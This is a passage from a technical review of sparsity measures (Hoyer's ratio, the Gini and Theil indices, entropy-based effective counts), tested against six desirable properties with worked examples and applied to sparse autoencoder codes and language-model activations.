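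density(z) = (L1/L2 − 1) / (√n − 1)

This penalty is 1 minus Hoyer's measure, with the L1 norm taken over absolute values. The vector z holds one latent's values on all n tokens in a training batch, so the penalty acts across inputs and not across latents. The formula in the 2025 paper has the number of latents in place of n, but the paper's code computes the density over the tokens.

Dooms and Gauderis chose a scale-free penalty because a penalty on the size of the activations is lowest when they are all zero, which encourages dead latents. A gradient step that lowers the density reduces values below L2²/L1 and increases values above it. For a latent with the values (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0) on six tokens, this threshold is 10/4 = 2.5, so the penalty raises the 3 and lowers the 1. An L1 penalty would lower both. This is a good argument, but neither of the two papers that use the penalty on these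 autoencoders reports how many latents were dead. The density is lowest when a latent is nearly dead, responding to only one token in the batch, so the reconstruction error is still needed to keep latents in use.

Another advantage of measuring across inputs is that more measures are unaffected by rescaling a single latent. When we score codes, only functions of L0 and the width are unaffected. Across inputs, the rescaling multiplies the whole vector z by one constant, so any measure with the ordinary scaling property stays the same.

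However, selective latents don't guarantee sparse codes. If one token in a batch activates every latent equally and the other tokens activate none, every latent has a density of 0, the best possible score, even though the code for that token has no zeros.

On a middle layer of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, raising α from 0 to 0.1 lowered the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without worsening reconstruction. Raising α further increased the reconstruction error, and at α = 1 about 2% of the latents still fired densely. For comparison, random values from a normal distribution have a density of about 0.8.

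These densities correspond to smaller shares of active tokens than Dooms and Gauderis imply when they state that k non-zero values out of n give a density of at most k/n. That bound is wrong because, if k values are equal and the rest are zero, the density is (√k − 1)/(√n − 1). A latent that is equally active on 100 of 10,000 tokens therefore scores 0.09, not 0.01. For large n, the share of active tokens for such a latent is roughly the square of its density, so the drop from 0.6 to 0.2 is like going from 36% of tokens to 4%.

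Even 4% is a lot for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, since it means more than 600 active latents per token. In a side experiment, Dooms and Gauderis applied TopK to bilinear latents and needed a k above 500 for competitive reconstruction, while their baseline, an ordinary TopK autoencoder, had a k of 50. Bilinear autoencoders often had a lower error than this baseline after a correction for the different reconstruction targets, but the comparison wasn't at matched sparsity.

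*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) keeps the penalty, with a default α of 0.3 and batches of 8,192 tokens, but first subtracts a learned offset from each latent's values. A latent can then count as sparse if it stays close to any fixed value, not just zero. For example, the values (5, 5, 5, 9) have a density of 0.92, but subtracting an offset of 5 gives (0, 0, 0, 4), which has a density of 0. With the offset, the penalty no longer satisfies rising tide, because the offset can absorb any constant added to all the values. It suits latents that carry information only when they depart from a baseline, but such a latent is non-zero on every token, and anyone reading the code has to know its baseline.

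The 2026 paper also compares autoencoders trained with different values of α between 0 and 1. Among those with similar sparsity, the spaces spanned by all their latents agreed by more than 90%, but the individual latents agreed by only 15–50%. The weight on the sparsity penalty therefore strongly affects which latents a person reads.

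## The Gini index

Hoyer's ratio fails only the cloning property. The Gini index satisfies all the properties, including cloning, and Hurley and Rickard recommend it for that reason. The index is 0 when all the entries of a vector are equal, and it approaches 1 when only one entry of a very long vector is nonzero.

### From the Lorenz curve to a formula

The index is easiest to see on a graph called the Lorenz curve. To draw one for [0, 1, 3, 5], we sort the entries from smallest to largest, add them up one at a time and divide each running total by the full total of 9.

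| Smallest entries counted so far | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their share of the total | 0% | 0% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 100% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives the curve. If all entries were equal, the curve would be a diagonal line, because the smallest 25% of entries would hold 25% of the total, and so on. The more of the total the largest entries hold, the further the curve falls below the diagonal. The Gini index is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve.

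In the example, the area under the curve consists of four strips, each 0.25 wide. Their average heights are 0, 0.056, 0.278 and 0.722, so the area is 0.264. The area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the area between the diagonal and the curve is 0.236. The Gini index is twice that, or 0.472.

Hurley and Rickard's formula does the same calculation without a graph. With c_(k) as the kth smallest entry,

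G(c) = 1 − 2 × Σ (c_(k)/L1) × (N − k + ½)/N

For four entries, the weights (N − k + ½)/N are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The weighted sum is 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 3 + 0.125 × 5 = 2.375. Dividing by 9 gives 0.264, the area under the curve, and 1 − 2 × 0.264 is 0.472 again. The weights fall with rank because Hurley and Rickard didn't want large entries to swamp the small ones.

Another version needs no sorting. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes the index in terms of the gaps between entries:

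G(c) = (sum of |cᵢ − cⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N²m)

Here m is the average entry. The six gaps between pairs of entries in [0, 1, 3, 5] are 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and 2, which add up to 17. The sum in the formula counts each gap twice, so G is 34/(2 × 16 × 2.25) = 0.472.

### Proofs of the six properties

The gap formula shows that the Gini index satisfies scaling and cloning. Multiplying every entry by a constant multiplies all the gaps and the average by that constant, so the constant cancels. Making M copies of a vector repeats every gap M² times and turns N² into M²N², so M² cancels and G stays the same.

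For Robin Hood, suppose we move α from a larger entry cᵢ to a smaller entry cⱼ, where α is at most half the gap between them. The average doesn't change, so any change in G comes from the gaps between entries. The gap between cᵢ and cⱼ shrinks by 2α. For any other entry, the gap to one of the two shrinks by α and the gap to the other grows by at most α. The sum of all the gaps therefore falls, and so does G.

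If the transfer doesn't change the order of the entries, the size of the fall is

2α × (difference in rank) / (N × L1)

The effect of a transfer on the Gini index depends on how many places apart the two entries are in the sorted list, whereas its effect on Hoyer's ratio depends on how far apart they are in size. For example, moving 1 unit from the largest entry of [0, 1, 3, 5] to the second smallest gives [0, 2, 3, 4]. The two entries are two ranks apart, so G falls by 2 × 1 × 2/(4 × 9) = 0.111, from 0.472 to 0.361.

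The other three properties follow from these three by the earlier derivations, and for two of them the gap formula also gives the exact change in G. Adding α to every entry doesn't change the gaps but raises the average from m to m + α, so it multiplies G by m/(m + α). For [1, 3, 5] and α = 0.5, G falls from 0.296 to 0.254.

Hurley and Rickard's proof of rising tide has Nα in one place where α belongs. The resulting inequality holds for every vector with more than one entry, so it would imply that G falls even when all the entries are equal. In that case G actually stays at 0. Correcting the error changes the condition to G > 0, which is true whenever the entries differ.

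For babies, appending zeros multiplies 1 − G by the old length divided by the new one. For a code with k non-zero entries out of N, this means

G(code) = 1 − (k/N) × (1 − G(non-zero entries))

The code (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0) has two non-zero entries, and G for [1, 3] is 0.25, so G for the whole code is 1 − (2/6) × 0.75 = 0.75. A code can therefore score high if few of its latents are active or if the active values are very unequal. In wide dictionaries, the fraction of latents that are active mostly determines G, and dead latents lower that fraction by adding zeros. With 50 active latents out of 64,000, G is at least 0.9992, whatever the active values are.

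### Small changes to the formula

Programs and papers use several versions of the index, and some lose one of its properties. The version in *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* equals G multiplied by N/(N + 1), because of the N + 1 in its formula. It gives 0.378 for [0, 1, 3, 5] but 0.420 for the clone, [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5], and the paper's table correctly lists it as failing cloning.

A different change gives the index a maximum of exactly 1. With Hurley and Rickard's formula, a vector with one non-zero entry scores 1 − 1/N, so [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] scores 0.8, as Rickard reports. Multiplying G by N/(N − 1) raises this score to 1, but this version also fails cloning, because it gives 0.630 for [0, 1, 3, 5] and 0.540 for its clone.

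The maximum is easy to get wrong. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers, uses Hurley and Rickard's formula to score how sparse an explanation is, but gives a value of 1 to a vector with a single non-zero entry. Hurley and Rickard are partly responsible, since they list a score of 1 for the sparsest case among the index's qualities. The error is negligible for an image with thousands of pixels but matters for a vector of five entries.

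### Other measures with all six properties

A measure has all six properties if it strictly falls under Robin Hood transfers, ignores scale and ignores cloning. Many formulas do this. One is the relative standard deviation from the earlier table, which economists call the coefficient of variation. Another is the Theil index, named after the Dutch economist Henri Theil:

T(c) = average of (cᵢ/m) × ln(cᵢ/m)

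An entry of zero contributes zero. Scaling all the entries doesn't change the index, because it uses only the ratio of each entry to the average m. Cloning doesn't change it either, because the index is itself an average. It satisfies Robin Hood because the graph of x ln x curves upwards, so moving two values closer together without changing their total lowers the sum of their x ln x terms.

| Test pair | S should | Gini | Theil |
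| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin Hood | fall | 0.472 → 0.361 | 0.449 → 0.325 |
| Scaling | stay the same | 0.472 → 0.472 | 0.449 → 0.449 |
| Rising tide | fall | 0.296 → 0.254 | 0.162 → 0.116 |
| Cloning | stay the same | 0.472 → 0.472 | 0.449 → 0.449 |
| Bill Gates | rise | 0.472 → 0.646 | 0.449 → 0.842 |
| Babies | rise | 0.472 → 0.648 | 0.449 → 0.855 |

If one vector's Lorenz curve lies below another's, every measure with the six properties ranks the vector with the lower curve as sparser. Rescaling and cloning don't change the curve, so we can bring the two vectors to the same length and total. A classical theorem then guarantees that Robin Hood transfers, which reduce sparsity, can turn the vector with the lower curve into the one with the higher curve.

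When the curves cross, the six properties don't settle the ranking. Take these two vectors:

a = [1, 1, 3, 3]

b = [11, 11, 11, 31]

The smallest half of the entries holds 25% of the total in a and 34.4% in b, so a's curve is lower at that point. The smallest three quarters hold 62.5% in a and 51.6% in b, so b's curve is lower there.

| Measure | a | b | Sparser vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
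| Gini | 0.250 | 0.234 | a |
| Theil | 0.131 | 0.127 | a |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.500 | 0.541 | b |
| Hoyer | 0.211 | 0.241 | b |

The first three measures in the table have all six properties, but they still rank a and b differently, because turning one into the other takes transfers with opposite effects on sparsity. Multiplying a by 8 gives [8, 8, 24, 24], which has the same total as b. To turn it into b, we move 7 from one 24 to the other, which makes the vector sparser, and then move 3 from the resulting 17 to each 8, which makes it less sparse.

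The change in the Gini index depends only on the amounts moved and how many ranks each one moves. The 7 moves up one rank, which gives 7 × 1 = 7. One 3 moves down two ranks and the other moves down one, which gives 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 9. Since the downward total is larger, G falls. The coefficient of variation and Hoyer's ratio depend on the sum of squares, which gives more weight to changes at the top. Moving the 7 adds 98 to the sum of squares and moving the two 3s removes 54, so both measures rise.

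The curves for the earlier codes u = (5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and v = (17, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) also cross. The Gini index is 0.744 for v and 0.5 for u, so it ranks v as sparser.

Some later papers overstate Hurley and Rickard's result. *Causality as a unifying approach between activation and connectivity analysis* (2011), a brain-imaging paper, uses the Gini index to measure how localized the detected activity was, and describes it as "the only one" that satisfies all desirable characteristics of a sparsity measure. But the preprint showed only that the Gini index was the one measure among the fifteen tested that had all six properties, and those fifteen did not include the Theil index or the coefficient of variation. Preferring the Gini index to every other measure requires another reason, such as wanting a transfer to count by rank and not by size.

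### Tests on random samples and speech

In Hurley and Rickard's Poisson experiment, described earlier, only three of the fifteen measures converged as the samples grew: kurtosis, Hoyer's ratio and the Gini index. Kurtosis did so only by shrinking towards zero. The number of zeros rose erratically, and the negated L1 norm and several other negated sums fell almost linearly, so these measures mostly tracked the length of the sample.

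The limits of Hoyer's ratio and the Gini index depend on the distribution. For a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5, the Gini index converges to 0.249 and Hoyer's ratio to 0.087. With a mean of 30, the limits are 0.103 and 0.016. Both measures are higher for the smaller mean, as Hurley and Rickard expected, since they considered Poisson distributions with small means sparser.

In the experiment with vectors of zeros and ones, every measure rose in some form as zeros became more likely, except one based on Shannon entropy. The Gini index, G, equals the share of zeros when all the non-zero entries are equal, so going from 100 ones to 10 in a vector of 100 entries raises it from 0 to 0.9.

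The straight line for the Gini index is easier to interpret than the late jump in kurtosis. But for vectors of zeros and ones, plotting the share of zeros gives the same line, so these vectors can't show what the Gini index adds to a count of zeros.

In Rickard's 2006 speech experiment, only kurtosis and a squared version of the Gini index peaked at the window length that separated voices best. To find that length, Rickard mixed recordings of two, three or four speakers, using more than 150 mixtures for each data point, and tried windows from 1 to 32,768 samples long. For each window length, he kept only the points in time and frequency where the target speaker was louder than all the others combined. The separation score rose as more of the target's energy was kept and fell as more of the others' energy got through.

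Rickard squared every magnitude before drawing the Lorenz curve for the Gini index, so each point on the curve gives a share of the signal's power. Squaring can reverse a ranking. The squared version gives 0.400 for a and 0.476 for b above, so b becomes the sparser vector.

Squaring also makes the index fail Robin Hood. On the pair that showed kurtosis failing it, [0.3, 1, 2] and [0.31, 0.99, 2], the transfer raises the squared version from 0.5121 to 0.5127. Rickard lists Robin Hood among the properties of the index for any exponent, but with squares it holds only for transfers of power, not magnitude. Both measures that matched the speech results therefore fail Robin Hood for magnitudes. The experiment is good evidence for the squared version on that task, but little evidence about the six properties or the plain index, which Rickard didn't test.

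### Dense hidden states

Unlike L0, the Gini index doesn't need exact zeros. Adding 0.001 to every entry of the code (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0) triples L0 but lowers G only from 0.750 to 0.749. The index therefore suits the raw activations of a language model, where almost every entry is non-zero.

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* applies this idea to the last hidden state, the vector from which a language model predicts its next token. The researchers asked whether this vector becomes sparser when the input is harder or less like the training data. They define both the Gini index and Hoyer's ratio, but they report results for Hoyer's ratio and other measures, such as the share of energy in the largest 5% or 10% of the entries.

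In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B received a passage that either agreed with what it had learned in training or contradicted it. Passages that contradicted its training raised Hoyer's ratio by about 0.038 and the share of energy in the top 5% by about 0.011. In another experiment, the researchers added five or ten wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that already had ten options. The more wrong answers they added, the sparser the last hidden state became, by every measure and in nearly all 14 subjects.

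Sparsity in the last layer tracks average difficulty across many inputs much better than the difficulty of a single problem. On a large set of mathematics problems, the correlation between difficulty and the top-10% share was 0.13 for one model and 0.27 for a smaller one. In the smaller model's eighth layer, it was slightly negative.

The Gini index would probably have given similar results, but it could have differed. The top-10% share is 1 minus the height of the Lorenz curve at 90%, so it depends on only one point. Two curves that differ in the expected direction at 90% and 95% can still cross lower down, where the Gini index weights differences just as heavily.

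*Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) reports the Gini index, G, for dense activations in agents trained by reinforcement learning. It computes G from a single vector containing the absolute values of all the activations. Among agents that used the paper's embedding method, a higher G correlated with a higher return, but this doesn't show that sparser activations caused the better performance.

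### Uses in autoencoder research

Gini scores for sparse autoencoder codes seem to be rare or missing from the literature. Papers usually report counts instead. *SynthSAEBench*, for example, has two sparsity metrics, the average L0 and the number of dead latents. Some research on sparse autoencoders does use the Gini index, but for vectors other than the codes.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies the Gini index to a latent's effect on the model's output. Each latent has a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the paper computes the Gini index and the coefficient of variation of the k highest scores. Restricting the index to the top k scores changes what it measures. If a latent promoted ten words equally and no others, its effect would be highly concentrated, but G for the top ten scores would be 0. The same would happen if we scored only the active latents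 of a TopK code, because we would leave out the zeros that make the code sparse.

*A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, the source of the gap formula, includes the index in the training objective. It applies the index to an autoencoder's responses to a family of transformations, where a low G means that the responses are even. The paper warns that G can be low when every response is equally weak, because the index ignores scale, and therefore doesn't treat a low G alone as evidence of detectability.

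A close relative of the Gini index has scored learned codes, though in a different kind of autoencoder and across inputs. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) uses the Treves–Rolls index from neuroscience:

(1 − effective count/N) / (1 − 1/N)

The numerator increases with the coefficient of variation, so it has all six properties. Dividing by 1 − 1/N makes the maximum 1, but the measure then fails cloning, as the Gini index does after the same division. The result is 0.562 for [0, 1, 3, 5] and 0.482 for its clone. This doesn't matter in the paper, because N is the number of images and stays fixed. The researchers varied the number of latents from 2 to 2,048 and found that individual latents were more selective when there were more of them. A measure based on how many latents exceeded a threshold showed the same trend.

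## Entropy-based counts

Unlike a Gini index of 0.9992, an effective count shows how many latents a person has to read, because it has the same unit as L0. The effective count used so far, (L1/L2)², belongs to a family of counts based on entropy. The best-known member uses Shannon entropy.

### From shares to a count

First we divide each entry by the sum of all the entries, which gives shares that add up to 1. For [0, 1, 3, 5] the shares are 0, 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. The Shannon entropy of the shares π₁, …, π_N is

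H = −(π₁ ln π₁ + … + π_N ln π_N)

where a share of zero contributes zero. In the example, H = 0.244 + 0.366 + 0.327 = 0.937. Raising e to this power gives the effective count, e^0.937 = 2.55. If k entries are equal and the rest are zero, each non-zero share is 1/k, so H is ln k and the count is exactly k.

Entropy measures how uncertain the result is when we draw one entry at random, with each entry's probability equal to its share. A draw from [0, 1, 3, 5] is more uncertain than a draw from two equally likely entries but less uncertain than a draw from three. Ecologists use the same formula to count the species in a community, and a rare species adds less to the count than a common one.

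Lopes (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, applied a whole family of these counts to signals. Each member has an order q, which can be any number from 0 to infinity:

s_q(c) = (π₁^q + … + π_N^q)^(1/(1 − q))

At q = 2, the squared shares of [0, 1, 3, 5] add up to 35/81 and the outer exponent is −1, so the count is 81/35 = 2.31. The formula doesn't work directly at 0, 1 and infinity, so Lopes takes limits there. The table also includes the earlier codes u = (5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and v = (17, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0).

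| q | Count | [0, 1, 3, 5] | u | v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | L0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | Lp at p = 0.5, divided by L1 | 2.74 | 4 | 3.50 |
| 1 | e^H | 2.55 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 2 | (L1/L2)² | 2.31 | 4 | 1.38 |
| ∞ | L1 / largest entry | 1.80 | 4 | 1.18 |

Small entries matter less as q grows, so the count falls or stays the same. The choice of q can therefore change which code ranks as sparser. For example, u is sparser than v when q is below about 0.41, and the order reverses above that.

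The order also determines how strongly noise affects the count. Adding 0.001 to every entry of (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0), as in the earlier noise test, triples L0. At q = 0.5 the count rises from 1.87 to 2.04, at q = 1 from 1.75 to 1.77, and at q = 2 only from 1.600 to 1.604.

Every count in the family is at most L0. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, an earlier paper by Lopes that uses only q = 2, shows that a continuous measure can't be a useful upper bound on L0. Any vector with zeros is arbitrarily close to vectors without zeros, whose L0 is N, so a continuous measure that never fell below L0 would have to equal N for that vector too. A measure that ignores tiny values must therefore sometimes be lower than the number of active latents.

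The same paper works out what the count at q = 2 implies about keeping only the T largest entries. Suppose the entries we drop add up to at most ε × √T × L2. The T entries we keep add up to at most √T × L2, so L1 is at most (1 + ε) × √T × L2. Squaring this gives

T ≥ s₂/(1 + ε)²

With ε = 1/3, a code with an effective count of 24 needs at least 14 latents to keep the dropped part small enough. The number guaranteed to be enough is much larger. For vectors with at least 100 entries, it is T = 2 ln N × s₂, which is 465 latents for this code at a width of 16,000. An effective count of 24 therefore doesn't mean that the 24 largest latents are enough.

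### The count against the six properties

We negate the count so that the measure rises with sparsity. The values below are for q = 1, with and without dividing by N.

| Test pair | S should | −e^H | −e^H/N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin Hood | fall | −2.55 → −2.89 | −0.638 → −0.722 |
| Scaling | stay the same | −2.55 → −2.55 | −0.638 → −0.638 |
| Rising tide | fall | −2.55 → −2.67 | −0.851 → −0.891 |
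| Cloning | stay the same | −2.55 → −5.10 (fails) | −0.638 → −0.638 |
| Bill Gates | rise | −2.55 → −1.72 | −0.638 → −0.431 |
| Babies | rise | −2.55 → −2.55 (fails) | −0.638 → −0.425 |

The proof for all vectors is short, because the Theil index from the previous section is just T = ln N − H. It follows that

e^H = N × e^(−T)

Dividing the count by N gives e^(−T), which falls as the Theil index T rises. The negative of this ratio therefore ranks all vectors in the same order as the Theil index and has the same six properties. Without the division, the negated count still ranks vectors of equal length in that order, so it keeps Robin Hood, scaling, rising tide and Bill Gates. It loses the other two because cloning a vector doubles N without changing T, which doubles the count, and appending a zero leaves every share, and so the count, unchanged.

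The other orders between 0 and infinity give the same results. A Robin Hood transfer raises the sum of qth powers when q < 1 and lowers it when q > 1, as we saw for Lp. The outer exponent 1/(1 − q) is positive in the first case and negative in the second, so the count rises either way. For q ≠ 1, dividing the count by N gives the same ranking as a pq-mean with exponents 1 and q. When both exponents equal 1, the pq-mean is constant, and Shannon entropy covers this case.

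Lopes proves that spreading magnitude more evenly never lowers the count, for every order including 0 and infinity. This is a weaker form of the Robin Hood property. At orders 0 and infinity the count can stay the same, which is why L0 and the ratio of L1 to the largest entry failed Robin Hood earlier.

### Relative and absolute measures

Dividing by N turns an absolute measure, which reports how many entries are in use, into a relative one, which reports what fraction are. We can also go the other way. Multiplying 1 − G by N, where G is the Gini index, gives

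N × (1 − G) = k × (1 − G(non-zero entries))

for a vector with k non-zero entries. This is also an effective count. It equals k when the k entries are equal, ignores appended zeros, and is 2.11 for [0, 1, 3, 5]. The Gini index and the effective counts therefore differ on cloning and babies because of the factor N, not because one uses ranks and the others use entropy or powers.

*Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* explains why entropy is normally absolute. In information theory, the vector lists the probabilities of a fixed set of events. Observing the same process for longer multiplies the number of times each event occurs but adds no new events, so the probabilities and the entropy stay the same. Pastor and colleagues interpret cloning for entropy as this longer observation, which makes it a form of scaling. They note that the number of possible events can be infinite, so entropy can't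 always be divided by it.

The paper's general entropy formula gives the same value when zeros are appended, yet its table lists Shannon entropy as having the babies property, which requires appended zeros to increase sparsity. According to the appendix, the table assumes division by the number of events.

To satisfy cloning in Hurley and Rickard's sense, we have to exponentiate the entropy before dividing by N. Dividing the entropy itself by N fails because joining a vector to its copy adds ln 2 to the entropy instead of doubling it. For [0, 1, 3, 5], the result is 0.937/4 = 0.234 before cloning and 1.630/8 = 0.204 after. Dividing by ln N, which puts entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, also fails, giving 0.676 before and 0.784 after.

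### Shares of squared magnitude

We can also compute the shares from squared magnitudes. Lopes traces this version to early work on wavelets by Coifman and Wickerhauser (1992), who used e^H with squared shares to measure effective dimension. Squares are natural when the directions are at right angles, because the squared lengths of the contributions then add up to the squared length of the reconstruction. In the code (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0), latents 2 and 5 have directions of length 1 at right angles, so latent 2 supplies 9/10 of the reconstruction's squared length. The count is 1.38 with squared shares and 1.75 with ordinary ones. In a wide dictionary, most directions aren't at right angles, so the squared lengths no longer add up to that of the reconstruction.

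The entropy-based count violates the Robin Hood property when shares are computed from squared entries. Moving 0.4 from the 2 to the 1 in [1, 2, 10] gives [1.4, 1.6, 10], which is more even, so the count should rise. It rises from 1.988 to 2.013 with ordinary shares but falls from 1.240 to 1.231 with squared shares. The transfer makes the two small entries more equal, which raises the count, but it also lowers the sum of their squares from 5 to 4.52. This increases the largest entry's share from 95.2% to 95.7%, which lowers the count by a larger amount.

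If we raise the magnitudes to a power t before computing the shares, the count of order q becomes a power of the ratio between L_(tq) and L_t. By Diao and colleagues' theorem, such a ratio can satisfy Robin Hood only if one of t and tq is at most 1 and the other is at least 1. If we square the magnitudes, t is 2, so q can be at most ½. At q = ½, the count is (L1/L2)², the same as the count of order 2 with ordinary shares. At q = 2, it is (L2/L4)⁴, which is 1 divided by kurtosis. This ratio comes from t = 2, not from t = ½ as Lopes states.

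### Why the preprint's entropy measures fail

In the preprint's table, the two measures based on Shannon entropy are the only ones of the fifteen without a single property. For the first, Hurley and Rickard give the formula

H_S = −(π₁ ln π₁² + … + π_N ln π_N²)

with squared shares. Since ln π² is 2 ln π, this is twice the entropy. Entropy is higher for more even vectors, so under their convention it needed a change of sign. They negated most of the measures that fall with sparsity, but Shannon's formula already begins with a minus sign, which may be why they left it alone. On the Robin Hood pair, H_S rises from 1.38 to 1.93 when it should fall.

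The sign also explains two of their observations. They find it odd that, under the entropy measures, the sparsest entries have a non-zero value below 1. The expression −c ln c² is largest at c = 0.37, so this value looks sparsest if we treat higher entropy as sparser. H_S was also the exception in their experiment with vectors of zeros and ones, because for a vector with k ones it equals 2 ln k, which decreases as k does.

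The preprint makes a separate mistake in saying that H_S fails scaling. Its counterexample is [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 6, 10], but both vectors have the same shares, so H_S is 1.38 for both. The formula as printed therefore satisfies only scaling. With the sign corrected, it satisfies scaling, rising tide and Bill Gates, the same three properties that the preprint credits to kurtosis. It still fails Robin Hood because it uses squares, and it fails cloning and babies because it doesn't divide by N.

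The second measure, H′_S, uses the entries themselves instead of shares:

H′_S = −(c₁ ln c₁² + … + c_N ln c_N²)

It really does fail scaling, going from −22.7 to −70.3 when the vector doubles. Changing its sign gives it Robin Hood and Bill Gates.

A third entropy measure in the preprint, H_G, is minus the sum of ln c². It has the right sign, and the table lists it as satisfying Robin Hood and rising tide. Both results hold for vectors without zeros. A single zero makes the score infinite, so H_G can't distinguish between sparse autoencoder codes.

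### How much a weak tail adds

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Effective Number of Nonzeros*, study the count e^H as a way to recover signals with many negligible entries. They compute it as 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, which gives the same number. Their first theorem splits it into two factors:

e^H = L0 × efficiency

The efficiency is 1 when the active entries are equal and falls as they become more unequal. It equals e^(−T), where T is the Theil index of the non-zero entries alone. For [0, 1, 3, 5] the count is 3 × 0.851, and for v it is 7 × 0.285. TopK fixes L0, so the count varies between codes only because the efficiency does.

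Another formula in the paper separates a code's main entries from its tail. If the tail holds a fraction δ of the total, the count is

e^h × (count of the main entries)^(1 − δ) × (count of the tail)^δ

where h = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). The earlier code from dictionary B had 20 values of 1 and 40 values of 0.05, so its tail holds 1/11 of the total. The three factors are 1.36, 15.2 and 1.40, which multiply to 28.9. For comparison, L0 is 60 and the count of order 2 is 24.1.

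He and colleagues describe the count as "immune" to wide tails of low energy. This is too strong for vectors as long as autoencoder codes. A counterexample is a code of 64,000 latents in which 50 equal latents hold all but a small part of the total, and that small part is spread evenly over the others.

| Tail's share of the total | L0 | Count at q = 1 | Count at q = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
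| 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1% | 64,000 | 57 | 51 |
| 10% | 64,000 | 142 | 62 |

When a tail of many small entries holds 10% of the total, the entropy count nearly triples, even though each tail entry is thousands of times smaller than a main one. A TopK code cannot have such a tail, but a ReLU code could have a milder one.

### Stability and recovery experiments

The paper's stability theorem concerns two signals, each with k large entries and a small tail, that produce nearly the same measurements. It assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the length of every vector with at most 2k non-zero entries, with a relative error of at most r in the squared length. The two signals can then differ on their large entries by at most

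√(2(N − 2k)/k) × r/(1 − r) × (length of both tails) + √(1 + r)/(1 − r) × (noise)

With r = 0.1, N = 512 and k = 10, the factor on the tails is 1.1. At N = 16,000 and k = 50 it is 2.8, so the guarantee weakens as the vector gets longer relative to k.

The proof divides the tail into blocks of k entries, largest first, and wrongly applies to the first block a bound that holds only for the later ones. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality across the blocks gives essentially the same result, so the conclusion still holds. But the bound depends only on k and the size of the tails, not on entropy. The theorem therefore supports ignoring small entries in general, but gives no reason to prefer the entropy count to (L1/L2)².

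The count is hard to optimize directly because each share depends on the sum of all the entries. In their experiments, He and colleagues instead minimize a penalty that replaces this sum with a constant C. They update C between rounds of optimization to match the L2 norm of the current solution. While C is fixed, the penalty depends on the signal's scale.

The first experiment tested recovery of 512-entry signals from 64 noisy measurements, with 100 trials per setting. The entropy penalty succeeded more often than L1 or a logarithmic penalty at noise levels of 1%, 2% and 3%. A trial counted as a success if the relative error was at most 5%. Because the largest non-zero entry in each signal was 1,000 times the smallest, a method could miss the weakest entries completely and still succeed. The result therefore shows that the entropy penalty recovers the dominant entries well, but not whether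 it recovers the faint ones.

The second experiment removed noise from three small images by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels. Quality in decibels (higher is better) was as follows.

| Image | L1 penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Entropy penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cameraman | 28.37 | 30.93 | 31.25 |
| Synthetic | 32.62 | 34.01 | 34.14 |
| Horse | 29.05 | 32.22 | 32.02 |

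The entropy penalty clearly beat L1. It beat the logarithmic penalty only slightly on two images and lost to it on the third. C stayed at 1 throughout, so these results are for a penalty that never adjusts to the signal's scale.

### Ablation effects

The clearest use of an effective count in autoencoder research is the test described earlier, in which Gao and colleagues switched off single latents and reported the order-2 count as a fraction of all the output scores. This is the relative version, so its negative has all six properties.

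If the changes followed a normal distribution centered on zero, the fraction would be 2/π, or about 64%. The reported values are 60% for ordinary channels of the model and 10–14% for latents. Switching off a channel therefore has an effect about as spread out as random noise, while a latent's effect is much more concentrated. An entropy count of the same changes would be at least as high as the count of order 2, so these percentages are comparable only with other counts of order 2.

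Gao and colleagues found that raising the number of active latents (L0) made each latent's effects sparser but made latents harder to explain with simple token patterns. Neither trend held when L0 approached the number of entries in the activation. One autoencoder can therefore score better than another on the sparsity of its codes but worse on the sparsity of its effects.

### Description length

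Entropy can also be used to score autoencoders by description length, the number of bits needed to record an activation for someone who already has the dictionary. These bits must encode which latents are active, their values to a chosen precision, and the remaining reconstruction error.

Unlike the counts above, description length depends on how often each latent is active across inputs. In the earlier example with four inputs and four latents, every code had one active latent, so every effective count was 1. Identifying the active latent takes no bits if it is always latent 1, but two bits if each input activates a different latent.

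Description length also penalizes a very wide dictionary that has a separate latent for every possible activation. All the effective counts give each of this dictionary's codes the best possible score of 1. But if the latents are equally common, each doubling of the width adds one bit to the description needed to identify the active latent.

Measuring the error in bits also shows how much an extra latent must improve reconstruction to be worthwhile. It must save more bits on the error than it takes to record. If the errors in the entries of the activation are independent and roughly normal, halving their typical size saves about one bit per entry at a fixed precision. Whether a latent is worthwhile therefore depends on the chosen precision, because an error smaller than the precision takes almost no bits to record, and reducing it further saves almost nothing.

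## What each property would reward in a sparse autoencoder

Each of the six properties describes a change to a vector, which in a sparse autoencoder corresponds to something that can happen to the activations or the dictionary. Whether a score should respond to that change depends on the score's purpose. Researchers mostly want to know how many active latents a person has to look up to understand one input. Scaling and rising tide serve this purpose well, but babies and cloning do not. The case for Robin Hood and Bill Gates depends on what the small activations contribute.

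### Activations of different sizes

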